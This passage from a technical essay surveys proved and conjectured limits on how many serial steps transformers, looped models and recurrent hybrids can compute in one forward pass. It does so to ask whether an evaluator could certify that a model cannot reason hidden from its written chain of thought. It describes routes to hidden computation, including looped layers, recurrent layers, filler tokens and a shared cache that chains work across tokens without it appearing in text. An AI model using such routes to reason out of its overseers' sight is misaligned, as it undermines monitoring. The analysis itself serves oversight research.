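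Even ignoring the difference in gates, a proof would have to reach 75 times the record lower bound of 60 to exceed the 4,490 steps of Gemma 3 1B. Accounting for the gates widens the gap. Two-input AND and OR gates can compute any function of 64 bits at a depth of about 70, so a function that needs a Boolean depth of 60 might need only one gate that accepts two 32-bit numbers. For circuits of such gates, only the trivial bound remains, which is that reading a million bits, or 31,250 such numbers, takes 15 levels.

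A better analysis of Andreev's function cannot improve the bound much, because *Shrinkage under Random Projections, and Cubic Formula Lower Bounds for AC^0* (2020) gives its formula size as n³, up to small factors. The function is also easy for a threshold circuit, which can count the 1s in each row and look up the result in constant depth. So a TC0 upper bound does not rule out this function at any input length, even though the function has the best proved depth bound.

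Counting gates instead of levels gives no stronger certificate. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (Li and Zhong, 2026) reports that the best published lower bound for an explicit function is 3.1n two-input gates, and that a recent preprint raises it to 3.5n. For 3-SAT, *A (17/7-o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (2026) proves a bound of about 2.4n. Even for the majority of n bits, the exact number of gates needed is unknown. *The Exact Complexity of Majority in Depth-Three Circuits with Bottom Fan-in Three* (Gurumukhani, Kleber and colleagues, 2026) places it between 2.5n and 4.5n. For a million bits, 3.5n is 3.5 million gates, while a model with a billion parameters performs roughly a billion multiplications for each token.

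Bounds for constant-depth circuits are much stronger, but only at small depths. *Super-Linear Gate and Super-Quadratic Wire Lower Bounds* (2015) proves that some explicit functions need more than linearly many threshold gates at depths two and three. For circuits of AND and OR gates, OpenAI broke a four-decade-old barrier at depth three this year, and Li and Zhong then strengthened the bound at every fixed depth. For a million bits and depth 100, their result raises the exponent in the required gate count from about 1.15 to 1.18, ignoring constant factors, so the bound still excludes nothing.

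An example of a usable theorem would be that no transformer with the layers, width and number format of Gemma 3 1B can multiply 1,000 random elements of A5 with more than 2 per cent accuracy. Much shallower circuits can do this task perfectly, so the proof would have to use some limit of transformers other than depth. Arguments about how much information can pass between positions give results at specific sizes, but for very shallow models. One example is the result of Chakrabarti and colleagues on numerical precision in one-layer transformers.

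Without a theorem, an evaluator could assume that a particular task needs a particular depth, much as cryptographers rely on SHA-256 although nobody has proved that it is hard to break. A circuit whose gates each compute any function of two 32-bit numbers can perform each of the hash's 64 rounds in three levels, so one block takes about 200 levels. Gemma 3 1B's bound of 1,954 levels is enough for roughly ten hashes in a row, each applied to the previous result. A chain of 100 hashes would take more than 19,000 levels, which exceeds Redwood Research's figure for every open chain-of-thought model. If no circuit of feasible size can compute the chain in far fewer levels, none of those models could compute it in one forward pass. That assumption concerns one function at one size, so it could support a finite certificate, but the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ is not evidence for it.

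## How many serial steps fit in a fixed number of layers, and what do loops and recurrent layers change?

A common rule of thumb is that a transformer with L layers can do at most L steps in sequence before it writes a token. This is a reasonable guide for tasks with no known shortcut, such as a chain of hashes. But the limit is far too low for tasks whose steps a model can combine in pairs, such as the A5 word problem, because the number of steps a model can handle then grows exponentially with its number of layers.

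### Combining steps in pairs

Suppose a prompt lists eight elements of A5, g₁ to g₈. A model that multiplied in one more element per layer would need seven layers to compute their product, but a model can also do it in three. In the first layer, each position fetches the element just before its own and multiplies the two, so position 6 holds g₅g₆ and position 8 holds g₇g₈. In the second, each position fetches the product from two places back, and position 8 gets g₅g₆g₇g₈. In the third, it fetches the product from four places back and gets the product of all eight elements.

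This works because a model can multiply a stretch in the middle of the list without knowing what came before it. The same method works for any machine with a fixed number of states that reads symbols one at a time. Each symbol corresponds to a table that gives the next state for every current state, and the tables for two neighbouring stretches combine into one. The sets of strings these machines can recognise are called regular languages.

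Liu, Ash and colleagues showed in 2023 that transformers can simulate all these machines with a number of layers proportional to log n, and called such solutions shortcuts. Their construction needs different weights for each input length, unusual position encodings, and a network without residual connections, the paths that add a layer's input to its output. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) removes these conditions. Its construction uses the same weights for every input length and runs a block of eight layers once for each doubling of the input length, followed by nine final layers. Much of the block works out which positions take part in the current round. A model with separate weights for every layer can have that information built in, so it needs only 4 log₂ n + 5 layers, with log₂ n rounded up.

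They also give a construction for deciding whether a path joins two nodes of a network. It starts from the direct links and repeatedly applies one rule: if a path of up to m links joins i to some node k, and another joins k to j, then a path of up to 2m links joins i to j. For n nodes, this takes 18 + 2 log₂ n layers, again rounding up. The table shows how far both constructions reach.

| Layers | Longest string, any regular language | Largest network |
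|---|---|---|
| 24 | 16 | 8 nodes |
| 32 | 64 | 128 nodes |
| 40 | 256 | 2,048 nodes |
| 80 | 262,144 | 2.1 billion nodes |

(Merrill and Sabharwal's introduction gives string lengths of 107 and 440,000 for 32 and 80 layers, which is what the formula yields without the rounding.)

The construction for networks needs n³ filler tokens to store intermediate results for n nodes, which limits how far its figures apply in practice. A network of 128 nodes would take about 2.1 million tokens, and a million-token prompt can handle only 99 nodes. The construction for strings doesn't need these filler tokens.

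This result weakens the case for a certificate more than the comparison of circuit depths did. That comparison showed only that circuits as deep as the model's can multiply long lists, while this result shows that a transformer can do so with suitable weights. Merrill and Sabharwal assume that attention goes only to the highest-scoring positions, but softmax attention can approximate this as closely as needed when the length is fixed. So it would be false to claim that no 80-layer transformer can multiply 1,000 elements of A5 in one forward pass, at least for models wide enough to hold the intermediate results.

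In 2024, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky showed that a fixed number of attention layers can simulate, and be simulated by, a fixed number of rounds on a cluster of machines that have limited memory and exchange messages between rounds. An algorithm that takes few rounds on such a cluster can therefore be turned into a transformer with few layers. Theorists also conjecture that a cluster needs about log n rounds to tell one cycle of n nodes from two shorter ones. If so, transformers of limited width need about log n layers to decide which nodes of a graph are connected.

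### What training finds

Training may not find suitable weights even if they exist. To test whether it does, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million A5 lists of up to 1,024 elements. They recorded the last position at which each model gave the right running product at least 95 per cent of the time, and kept the best of several runs. The results fit the line d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8, where d is the number of layers and n is the length reached. Each doubling of the length took 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in the construction. On this line, 12 layers reach about 55 elements and 24 layers reach about 313.

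Extra width helped far less than extra depth. With six layers, each doubling of the width added only about seven elements, from roughly 9 at width 128 to 30 at width 1,024. If that trend continued, a six-layer model would need a width of about 2⁴⁹ to match the 24-layer one. The exact figure is unreliable because it is extrapolated from only four widths, but it agrees with the theory that width is a poor substitute for depth on this task.

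The models that He and colleagues trained without a chain of thought showed a similar pattern with fewer layers. The number of elements these models tracked hardly depended on the length of the list.

| Layers | Elements tracked | Average growth per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 | ×2.8 |
| 4 | about 30 | ×2.3 |
| 8 | about 110 | ×1.8 |

Growth can exceed ×2 because a layer has several attention heads and can fetch more than two stretches at once. The eight-layer figure may be too low, since the longest lists had 128 elements. On Merrill and Sabharwal's line, eight layers would reach only about 31 elements, so the number of layers per doubling depends heavily on how the model is trained. An evaluator can't measure that number on one kind of model and apply it to another.

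Some trained models do not learn the shortcut at all. In an informal experiment, transformers with one to five layers had to add and multiply modulo 5 without writing down intermediate results, while writing out answers to an unrelated task. Each extra hidden step took about three more layers. At that rate an 80-layer model would manage about 27 steps, although a construction that combines steps in pairs would manage hundreds of thousands. The experimenter used about a million training examples and expected somewhat better results from longer training.

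The constructions also suggest why small transformers need more layers for longer lists even on the solvable group A4 × Z5, where a constant number is enough for any length. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) shows how to solve the word problem of any solvable group at every length, using eight layers for each prime factor of the group's size. A4 × Z5 has 60 = 2 × 2 × 3 × 5 elements, so it takes 32 layers. Combining elements in pairs takes 29 layers for a list of 64 elements, so the constant-depth method uses fewer layers only on longer lists. At the lengths in these experiments, the constant-depth method may offer little advantage.

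### Loops

A looped transformer feeds the output of a block of layers back into the same block several times in one forward pass. This makes the model deeper without adding weights. With a fixed number of loops, it is equivalent to an ordinary transformer in which some layers share weights, so the TC0 bound still holds. He et al. point out that the bound also covers models that feed back vectors instead of tokens, as long as the number of these hidden steps is constant. A vector can carry much more information than a token, but it doesn't make the circuit deeper.

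The TC0 bound fails when the number of loops grows with the input length n. TCᵈ is defined like TC0 but allows circuit depth proportional to (log n)ᵈ. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that transformers with about (log n)ᵈ loops and a polynomial number of filler tokens solve exactly the problems in TCᵈ. With this padding, about log n loops are therefore enough for every problem in NC1 and L, because TC1 contains both classes. For any fixed d, these transformers cannot solve P-complete problems such as Horn satisfiability unless TCᵈ contains every problem in P.

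Precision matters less with loops than without them. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* shows that at constant precision, the same looped models reach ACᵈ, which has no majority gates, instead of TCᵈ. But AC1 contains NC1, so log n loops make the A5 word problem solvable at either precision.

Every deployed model has a maximum number of loops, so the difference between a fixed and a growing number is largely a matter of description. In the construction from *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, 20 runs of the eight-layer block are enough for a million elements of A5. A model with a hard limit of 20 loops is in TC0, but with the right weights it could solve the A5 word problem at every length an evaluator could test. The useful measure is the total number of layers a token passes through, including repeats.

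Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model design, described several looped models with public weights in September 2026. The largest loop counts come from Huginn, a research model. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, 2025) trained it with a randomly chosen number of loops so that users can set the number themselves.

| Model | Layers stored | Loops | Layers applied |
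|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Ouro 2.6B | 48 | 4 | 192 |
| Huginn 3.5B | 8 | 32 | 132 |
| Huginn 3.5B | 8 | 64 | 260 |

(In Huginn, only the middle four of the eight layers repeat.)

More loops do not always help. Nanbeige's developers found that a third loop brought only a small gain for the extra computation. Huginn's score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday knowledge, levelled off after about eight loops, but its scores on mathematics and programming problems kept improving with more loops. An evaluator who tested Huginn at eight loops would therefore learn little about what it can do at 64.

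### Recurrent layers

A loop repeats layers at one position, while a recurrent layer passes a state from each position to the next. In older recurrent networks, the new state can be any function of the old state and the current token, including a nonlinear one. One such layer can multiply out an A5 list of any length by storing the running product. But these networks are slow to train because they must process the tokens one at a time.

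Newer designs restrict the update to a linear form, Sₜ = AₜSₜ₋₁ + bₜ, where Sₜ is the state after token t, and the matrix Aₜ and the term bₜ depend on that token. Two consecutive linear updates are equivalent to a single linear update, so the hardware can combine updates in pairs and process a sequence of n tokens in about log n rounds. A transformer needs several layers for each round, but one linear recurrent layer does all of them.

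The matrices determine what such a layer can track. In Mamba, a widely used design, they are diagonal, so each entry of the state changes separately. Multiplying n diagonal matrices means multiplying n numbers for each entry, which TC0 circuits can do. Mamba therefore stays in TC0, as does its predecessor S4, which applies the same matrix at every step. In the informal experiment with hidden arithmetic, a four-layer Mamba did worse than a four-layer transformer until the experimenter let the entries of its state interact.

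A design called DeltaNet lets them interact. Its matrix is I − βkkᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and k is a vector of length 1 computed from the token. It multiplies the part of the state that points along k by 1 − β and leaves the rest alone. Take k = (1, −1)/√2 and a state with two entries, a and b:

- With β = 1, both entries become (a + b)/2, and the layer can no longer tell which was which.
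- With β = 2, the entries become b and a, so the layer has swapped them.

A swap requires the matrix's eigenvalue 1 − β to be negative, but the original DeltaNet kept β between 0 and 1. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024) extended the range to 2 without adding compute in training or use. One layer can then follow any sequence of swaps of two objects, as in a shell game. Other rearrangements take several layers because each one amounts to several swaps, as *DeltaProduct* (2025) explains.

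*Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a complexity class for each kind of layer. DeltaNet belongs to PNC1, which lies between NC1 and L. PNC1 consists of the problems that circuits of depth proportional to log n can solve by adding and multiplying numbers and checking whether the result is positive.

| Design | Class | A5 lists of every length in one pass |
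|---|---|---|
| Attention, fixed number of layers and loops | TC0 | no, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| S4, Mamba | TC0 | no, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| PD-SSM (each matrix moves and rescales entries) | NC1 | yes |
| DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues, RWKV-7 | PNC1 | yes |
| DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues | within PNC1 | open, if rounding counts |
| Nonlinear recurrent network, log precision | L | yes |

In their experiments, nonlinear networks and DeltaNet-style layers learned to multiply long lists of matrices, a PNC1-complete task, but transformers and Mamba did not. Only the nonlinear networks did well on an L-complete connectivity task.

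### Hybrid models in use

Recurrent layers have a fixed-size state, so unlike attention layers, they cannot look up arbitrary details from a long prompt. Many recent models therefore combine the two. A model that combines attention and Mamba layers is still in TC0, because each layer is in TC0 and so is any composition of a fixed number of TC0 functions. Using DeltaNet layers instead of Mamba may take the model outside TC0.

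*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li et al., 2026) presents an open 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. Three quarters of its layers are Gated DeltaNet layers, a version of DeltaNet whose state can also fade over time, with negative eigenvalues allowed. No TC0 certificate can apply to this design unless TC0 equals NC1. Combining recurrent and attention layers also lets the model do things that neither kind of layer can do alone. For example, a program might store a long list of bits and five variables that point to places in it, swap the variables many times, and then read the bit that the first variable points to. The recurrent layers can track the swaps, and an attention layer can fetch the bit. With enough filler tokens, such hybrids can solve every problem in NC1.

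The same paper notes that Qwen3-Next and Qwen 3.5 from Alibaba and Kimi Linear from Moonshot also use Gated DeltaNet, but without the negative eigenvalues. With exact arithmetic, such layers cannot compute parity. But *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* constructs one that uses rounding to tell whether a string has even length, and leaves open exactly what such layers can track. The known upper bound for the DeltaNet family is PNC1, which contains the A5 word problem, so the bound doesn't rule out that these models can track A5. They are hard for an evaluator to classify because nobody has proved that they can track A5, and no published theorem places them in TC0.

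Experiments in the same paper show how much the design matters after training. Its authors trained models with 275 million parameters to follow variables through 8 to 256 assignments, and tested them on up to 64,000. In the hardest version, where assignments could swap two variables, the results were:

- Transformers did not fully learn the task even at the lengths they trained on.
- Gated DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues learned those lengths and got worse immediately beyond them.
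- Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues kept working up to roughly ten times the training length.

An easier version of the task replaced each swap with an addition to a variable, modulo a maximum. Both kinds of Gated DeltaNet generalised to its longest sequences, although the older theory, which assumed exact arithmetic, had suggested that the kind without negative eigenvalues would fail.

A model that the TC0 bound does not apply to may still lack the ability in question. Without special training, the released Olmo Hybrid did no better than chance on the hardest version of the problem at any length, even with the best of six ways of writing it. The model had apparently not learned from ordinary text to use its recurrent layers in this way.

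### What is public about GPT-6 Astra

Developers of closed models often do not reveal which of these designs they use, which can leave evaluators guessing. For example, in early September 2026, shortly before GPT-6 Astra's release, The Information reported that OpenAI had built the model with recurrent depth, another name for looping. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*, adds that the technique applies to part of the model.

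Pachocki responded to that report by saying that the depth of Astra's computation graph is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. His statement neither confirms nor denies looping. Raschka thinks looping is highly likely, but notes that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would fit the statement equally well. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an online analysis, guesses that Astra runs three or four loops.

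If "depth" has its ordinary meaning, Pachocki's statement still usefully rules out a model with hundreds of times GPT-4's depth. But OpenAI has never published GPT-4's number of layers, so the statement doesn't give a limit in layers. A factor of two in depth also matters for tasks that a model can solve by combining elements in pairs. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, going from 40 layers to 80 raises the maximum string length from 256 to 262,144. The gain was much smaller in He and colleagues' training runs, where going from four layers to eight raised the number of elements the model could handle from about 30 to about 110.

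The statement also describes the models as OpenAI runs them now. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whom the analysis quotes, asked whether Astra has a "dial" that is set low today but that OpenAI could easily turn up. Huginn has such a setting. A certificate for Astra at its current number of loops would no longer apply once someone raised that number.

The attention cache also limits the number of serial steps in a looped model. At each token, a model stores what each layer computed so that later tokens can read it. A looped model normally keeps a separate cache for each loop, so the third loop at a new token reads only what the third loop stored at earlier tokens. Information can move forward along the text or up through the loops, but never back to an earlier loop. However long the text is, a chain of computation can't be longer than the full set of layers applied at one token, counting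 every loop, unless it passes through tokens the model writes.

Keeping a separate cache for each loop takes a lot of memory, and Geiping and colleagues say their design supports sharing the cache between loops. Suppose a model runs ten loops per token but has room for only five sets of cache entries, so loop 6 overwrites the entries of loop 1. At the next token, loop 1 reads what loop 6 stored at the previous token, and so builds on five loops of earlier work. Loop 6 then passes the result to the token after that. Each token adds five loops to the chain, so after 1,000 tokens the chain is about 5,000 loops long, and none of that work has to appear in the text. The TC0 proofs do not cover such a model, because its depth grows with the length of the sequence.

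Whether this affects an answer given without a chain of thought depends on how the system processes the prompt. If it processes all the tokens together, every token finishes loop 1 before any token starts loop 6, so the long chain cannot form. The chain can form if the system processes the prompt one token at a time, or while the model generates text, even meaningless text.

It is a conjecture, without public evidence, that Astra shares its cache in this way. Astra's high scores on long calculations without written steps don't show whether it does. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* instead assumes that Astra passes nothing more between tokens than an ordinary transformer does. Pachocki's statement would rule out a shared cache if "depth" covers a whole response, but not if it covers only the work done for one token.

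According to Kahn, Pachocki said that OpenAI would share more about Astra's architecture later. To establish the first premise of a certificate for any closed model, an evaluator would need the developer to disclose:

- the number of layers a token passes through, counting repeats, and the highest number of loops the model can run
- whether an early loop can read cache entries that a later loop wrote, and whether the system reads the prompt all at once
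- the type of any recurrent layers, and for DeltaNet layers the range of β.

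## How much do width and filler tokens add?

Adding layers or loops lets a model do more steps in sequence, while adding width lets it do more in each step. The TC0 bound allows any width that grows as a power of the input length, so widening a model within that limit doesn't take it out of the class. At a fixed input length, though, extra width can make up for missing layers.

### What counts as width

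A transformer can be wide in four ways:

- The vector at each position can have more entries.
- Each attention layer can have more heads. Every head computes its own weighted average over the other positions.
- The feed-forward networks can have more hidden units, or more experts.
- The input can have more positions, since the model processes all of them in parallel.

Kolaitis and Sengupta define width as the product Hdp, where H is the number of heads, d the vector size and p the number of bits per number. If d is the size of one head's output, the product is roughly how many bits one position can receive from the rest of the prompt in one layer. It leaves out hidden units and experts, which only process information that has already reached a position.

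An extra head can sometimes replace a layer. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) studies a task in which a model predicts the next token from whatever followed earlier occurrences of the last k tokens. Three layers with one head each can do this, and so can two layers if the first has two heads.

Hidden units can replace layers by storing answers. A feed-forward network can hold a table with one hidden unit per entry, each responding to a single combination of inputs. For products of A5 elements, a table of pairs takes 3,600 units, a table of triples 216,000, and a table of quadruples about 13 million. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 49,152 hidden units per layer, enough for pairs but not for triples. Multiplying a list of 1,000 elements takes ten rounds with pairs, seven with triples and five with quadruples, so going from ten rounds to five takes 3,600 times as many units.

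Experts reduce the computation needed to use such storage. A router could choose among 60 experts by the first element of a triple, so each expert would need only 3,600 entries. A network that exploits the group's structure might need far fewer units than a plain table, so these figures don't show what a model cannot do. But they are consistent with the training results for six-layer transformers, which gained only about seven elements each time their width doubled.

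### What one attention layer can carry

For single-layer models, theorists can prove limits without any conjecture by counting the bits that attention carries. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) does this for function composition. The model reads a prompt that lists two functions, such as everyone's mother (g) and everyone's profession (f), and must then give the profession of John's mother. Each function has n possible inputs and n possible outputs.

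In the proof, three hypothetical people run the layer together. Faye knows f, Grace knows g, and Xavier has to answer the question about x. Faye and Grace can send messages to Xavier but not to each other.

1. An attention head divides a weighted sum of vectors by the sum of the weights. Each person can add up the contribution of their own part of the prompt.
2. For each head, Faye sends Xavier d numbers for the top of the fraction and one for the bottom. That makes H(d + 1)p bits in total. Xavier adds Grace's numbers and his own, then finishes the layer's computation.
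3. Faye does not know g, so her message cannot depend on which value of f Xavier needs.
4. There are nⁿ possible functions f, and telling them all apart takes n log₂ n bits. If Faye sends fewer, two different functions produce the same message. They differ at some input z, and if g(x) = z, Xavier cannot know which answer is right.

One layer therefore fails whenever H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n. Adding hidden units or experts does not help, because the proof already lets Xavier compute anything from what he receives.

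The proof regroups a sum, which could change the result if the model rounds after every addition. If the prompt lists f first, however, Faye can send Xavier her running totals, and he can continue from there because the proof puts no limit on what Grace tells him.

GPT-3's layers have 96 heads of dimension 128. With 16-bit numbers, Faye sends 96 × 129 × 16 = 198,144 bits, and n log₂ n first exceeds this at n = 14,350. Two of these constants need care:

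- Peng and colleagues call d the embedding dimension, but their proof counts the output of one head. Using GPT-3's full embedding size of 12,288 instead would raise the threshold to about 950,000.
- Faye's numbers are partial sums, which hardware often keeps in 32 bits. That would raise the threshold to about 27,000.

Even at 27,000, the 54,000 facts would fit into a million-token prompt if each took no more than 18 tokens.

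The result also limits average accuracy. Let R be the shortfall, n log₂ n − H(d + 1)p. For random functions, Peng and colleagues prove an error rate of at least R/(3n log₂ n), a bound that never exceeds one third. An earlier line of their proof gives a much stronger bound for large n, (R/n − 1)/log₂ n. The table gives both bounds for the layer with 16-bit numbers. The last column gives the error rate if Faye sends as many values of f as fit into her message.

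| n | Least error, published formula | Least error, earlier line of the proof | Error if Faye sends what fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 10% | 24% | 31% |
| 50,000 | 25% | 68% | 75% |
| 100,000 | 29% | 82% | 88% |
| 1,000,000 | 33% | 94% | 99% |

This result has nearly everything an evaluator could want from a certificate, since it holds at a definite length, on random inputs, for all weights, and without relying on a conjecture. But it covers only one layer. With two layers, the first can fetch g(x) and the second can look up f at that value. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the argument fails for multiple layers.

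They also observe that g hardly matters in the proof. One layer has the same difficulty answering "where was Einstein born?" after a list of birthplaces if the answer must appear at the last token. That token does not contain Einstein's name, so the model must first fetch the name and then search the list for it.

Other results for a single attention layer vary the task and the resources:

- *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (2024) proves that one layer cannot compose functions even with unlimited precision, if the embedding and the output network grow more slowly than any power of n.
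- *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) shows that for one step of a depth-first search on N nodes, a single layer must deliver on the order of N² bits to the output position. With two layers, about N log N bits per layer are enough. For 1,000 nodes, that is roughly a million bits against 10,000, ignoring constant factors.
- *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) considers one attention layer with recurrent layers around it. The proved minimum for function composition then falls from about n log n to about √n, and whether √n is the true minimum is open.

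Bounds of this kind usually limit a product of sizes, such as the number of heads, the dimension and the precision. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) points out that they do not show that a given number of heads fails regardless of dimension and precision. Extra width cannot always replace a head, since the same paper cites a task that two narrow heads can do but one head of any width cannot.

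### Several layers without a conjecture

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves the first such bound for transformers with several layers. The bound covers decoders, the transformers used to generate text, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

Their task is a chain of L functions. The first computes i₁ = z₁(i₀) from a starting value i₀. Each later function takes one part of a question w and the previous result, so i₂ = z₂(w₁, i₁), i₃ = z₃(w₂, i₂), and so on. The prompt lists the functions from last to first, followed by i₀ and then w, so the positions that describe the functions cannot attend to the question.

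A decoder with L + 1 layers can do this task with a very small width. Chen and colleagues prove that a decoder with L layers cannot do it if its width Hdp is at most n^(1/2^(4L)), where n is the prompt length. As in the one-layer proof, they model the computation as people who hold different parts of the prompt and exchange messages, with one round per layer. After each round, they find a large set of functions that would all have produced the same messages so far. If the set is still large after the last round, some of its functions require different answers, but the model gives the same answer for all of them.

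The exponent shrinks extremely fast as layers are added. For heads like GPT-3's, Hdp is 96 × 128 × 16 = 196,608, and the table shows how long a prompt must be for the bound to apply.

| Layers | Width must be at most | Prompt length needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(1/16) | about 10⁸⁵ tokens |
| 2 | n^(1/256) | about 10¹³⁵⁵ tokens |
| 3 | n^(1/4,096) | about 10²¹⁶⁸³ tokens |
| 80 | n^(1/2³²⁰) | 10 to the power 10⁹⁷ tokens |

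For a model with dozens of layers, the bound is vacuous at any possible prompt length, even if the model is narrower. The function sizes that Chen and colleagues use for two layers require more than 10¹³⁰ tokens even if Hdp is 1.

The position of the question also matters. Chen and colleagues note that an encoder, where each position can also attend to later ones, needs only about log L layers for this task. Putting w at the start of the prompt should give a decoder the same advantage, because every entry of every function could then attend to w and the model could combine neighbouring functions in pairs. For 80 functions, that would take about nine layers instead of 81.

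The proof avoids the obstacles to lower bounds for threshold circuits by relying on the restriction to earlier positions. *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026) builds on the same communication model and credits Chen and colleagues with a width bound for the iterated index function. But *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports that a comparable bound still appears to be open for ordinary multi-step lookup, such as finding the employer of a friend's teacher. Without one, an evaluator has to rely on conjectures, because lookup chains can encode A5 products.

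Chen and colleagues also prove an advantage for chain of thought, since a one-layer model can do their task if it writes L steps. Peng and colleagues prove a related result, that a one-layer model must write at least √(n/Hdp)/100 steps to apply a function repeatedly. For GPT-3's sizes, this bound reaches one step only when n is about two billion.

### Filler tokens as workspace

Filler tokens widen the computation by adding positions, each with its own vector and attention in every layer, but they don't add layers.

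Suppose a prompt lists 100 numbers and asks whether any three of them, with repeats allowed, add up to zero modulo some large number. For two numbers the search is easy, because each position knows which partner it needs and attention can look for it. For three, a model could use 10,000 filler tokens, one for each ordered pair of positions:

1. In the first layer, each filler token fetches its two numbers and adds them.
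2. In the second, it looks for a number that brings the sum to zero.
3. In the third, the answer position checks whether any filler token found one.

A longer list needs more filler tokens but no more layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2025 that this approach extends to all of TC0. They start from a known theorem that every problem in uniform TC0 has a logical formula of fixed size. The formula can refer to the token at position i, compare positions, join statements with AND and OR, and use the phrases "for some i", "for every i" and "for most pairs i, j". If it has k variables, the model gets nᵏ filler tokens, one for each way of assigning positions to the variables. It then works out the formula from the inside:

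1. To check whether the token at position i is, say, the letter a, each filler token fetches the token at the position it assigns to i.
2. The feed-forward network handles AND and OR.
3. For "for some i", each filler token attends equally to all those that agree with it on the other variables, and averages their results. The statement is true if the average is above zero. For "for every i" the average must be one, and for "for most pairs" it must exceed one half.

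Each level of nesting in the formula takes one layer, so the number of layers does not depend on n. Conversely, adding nᵏ filler tokens makes the input only polynomially longer, so the TC0 upper bound still applies. Transformers with polynomially many filler tokens therefore solve exactly the problems in uniform TC0.

*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) simulates a circuit more directly, using one filler token for each gate and one for each wire. One transformer layer copies values onto the wires, and the next adds them up at the gates, so a circuit of depth D takes about 2D layers.

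In practice, the number of filler tokens required severely limits problem size. A million-token context has room for a problem of at most 999 tokens if the formula has two variables, 99 if it has three, and 31 if it has four.

### What the equivalence assumes

Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses numbers of about log n bits and attention that splits its weight equally among the highest-scoring positions. Softmax approximates this kind of attention only up to a fixed length. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* proves that softmax can match it exactly if its temperature setting may change with the input length. That result is for fixed-point numbers and, according to the paper, may not carry over to floating point.

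Decoders need additional filler tokens because a token in the prompt cannot attend to later tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a decoder with ℓ layers can simulate an encoder with ℓ layers if it has ℓn filler tokens. The filler tokens form ℓ blocks of n tokens, and in each layer, each block attends to the one before it. The first block can attend to the whole prompt because it comes after it. A decoder with these filler tokens can also avoid the limit that Chen and colleagues proved, since an encoder can do their task in about log L layers.

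Nobody has proved that any problem in TC0 requires filler tokens at log precision. London and Kanade prove that filler tokens add power when precision is constant and the weights may differ for each input length. Extending this to log precision would take much stronger lower bounds for threshold circuits, because a circuit that simulates attention has about n² wires and the best general lower bounds are barely above n. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* conjectures that transformers without filler tokens miss part of TC0, because their work is limited to a fixed power of n, while TC0 allows any power.

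Wider vectors may serve the same purpose as filler tokens. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers can reach all of TC0 without filler tokens if the embedding width grows as a power of n, but *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* treats how far width can replace them as an open question. The papers may differ because Kolaitis and Sengupta's result is non-uniform, meaning that it allows unrelated weights for each input length.

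### One problem, two prompt lengths

A model may thus be unable to solve a problem in TC0 from a short prompt but able to solve it from a longer one, with the same weights and no chain of thought. A repeated question or an unrelated document could provide the workspace instead of blank tokens, provided it comes after the problem. Text before the problem cannot help in this way, because the vectors a decoder computes there don't depend on the problem.

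An evaluator who argues from a model's limited width therefore has to set a maximum length for the whole input, including anything a user might append. Testing 100-token problems in 200-token prompts would provide little evidence about how the model handles the same problems followed by 10,000 more tokens.

The model must also have learned to use the extra positions. London and Kanade's small transformers learned parity with filler tokens only when they were also trained to output, at the j-th filler token, whether at least j of the input bits were 1. If a model fails a test with filler tokens, the cause may therefore be its training rather than a lack of workspace.

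Under the same conjecture as before, polynomially many filler tokens don't raise the asymptotic upper limit of 1/60 on accuracy for the A5 word problem. They also help little with a chain of hashes, because they add no layers.

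## What changes when tokens are sampled, repeated or fed back?

The TC0 bound covers a forward pass only up to the probabilities it outputs. A deployed system then samples a token from these probabilities, and may also run the model again on the result or collect many answers to the same question. Some of these additions keep the whole system in TC0, but others invalidate a certificate even though each pass stays within the bound.

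### One sampled token

Suppose a model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The sampler computes the cumulative sums 0.5, 0.8 and 1, draws a random number between 0 and 1, and picks the first token whose sum exceeds that number. If the number is 0.62, the sampler picks the second token.

He and colleagues show that a threshold circuit can sample a token at constant depth. The circuit computes the model's raw scores for all tokens (the logits), turns them into probabilities, computes the cumulative sums by iterated addition, and compares all the sums with a random number at once. The random number is supplied as extra input bits, which makes this a randomised TC0 circuit. At temperature zero, the system always picks the most probable token, so the circuit needs no random bits.

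Leonard Adleman's general argument from 1978 removes the randomness, as in the last step of the proof of the A5 ceiling. If a circuit answers every yes-or-no question correctly two thirds of the time, a majority vote among enough copies errs so rarely that one fixed choice of random bits gives the right answer for every input.

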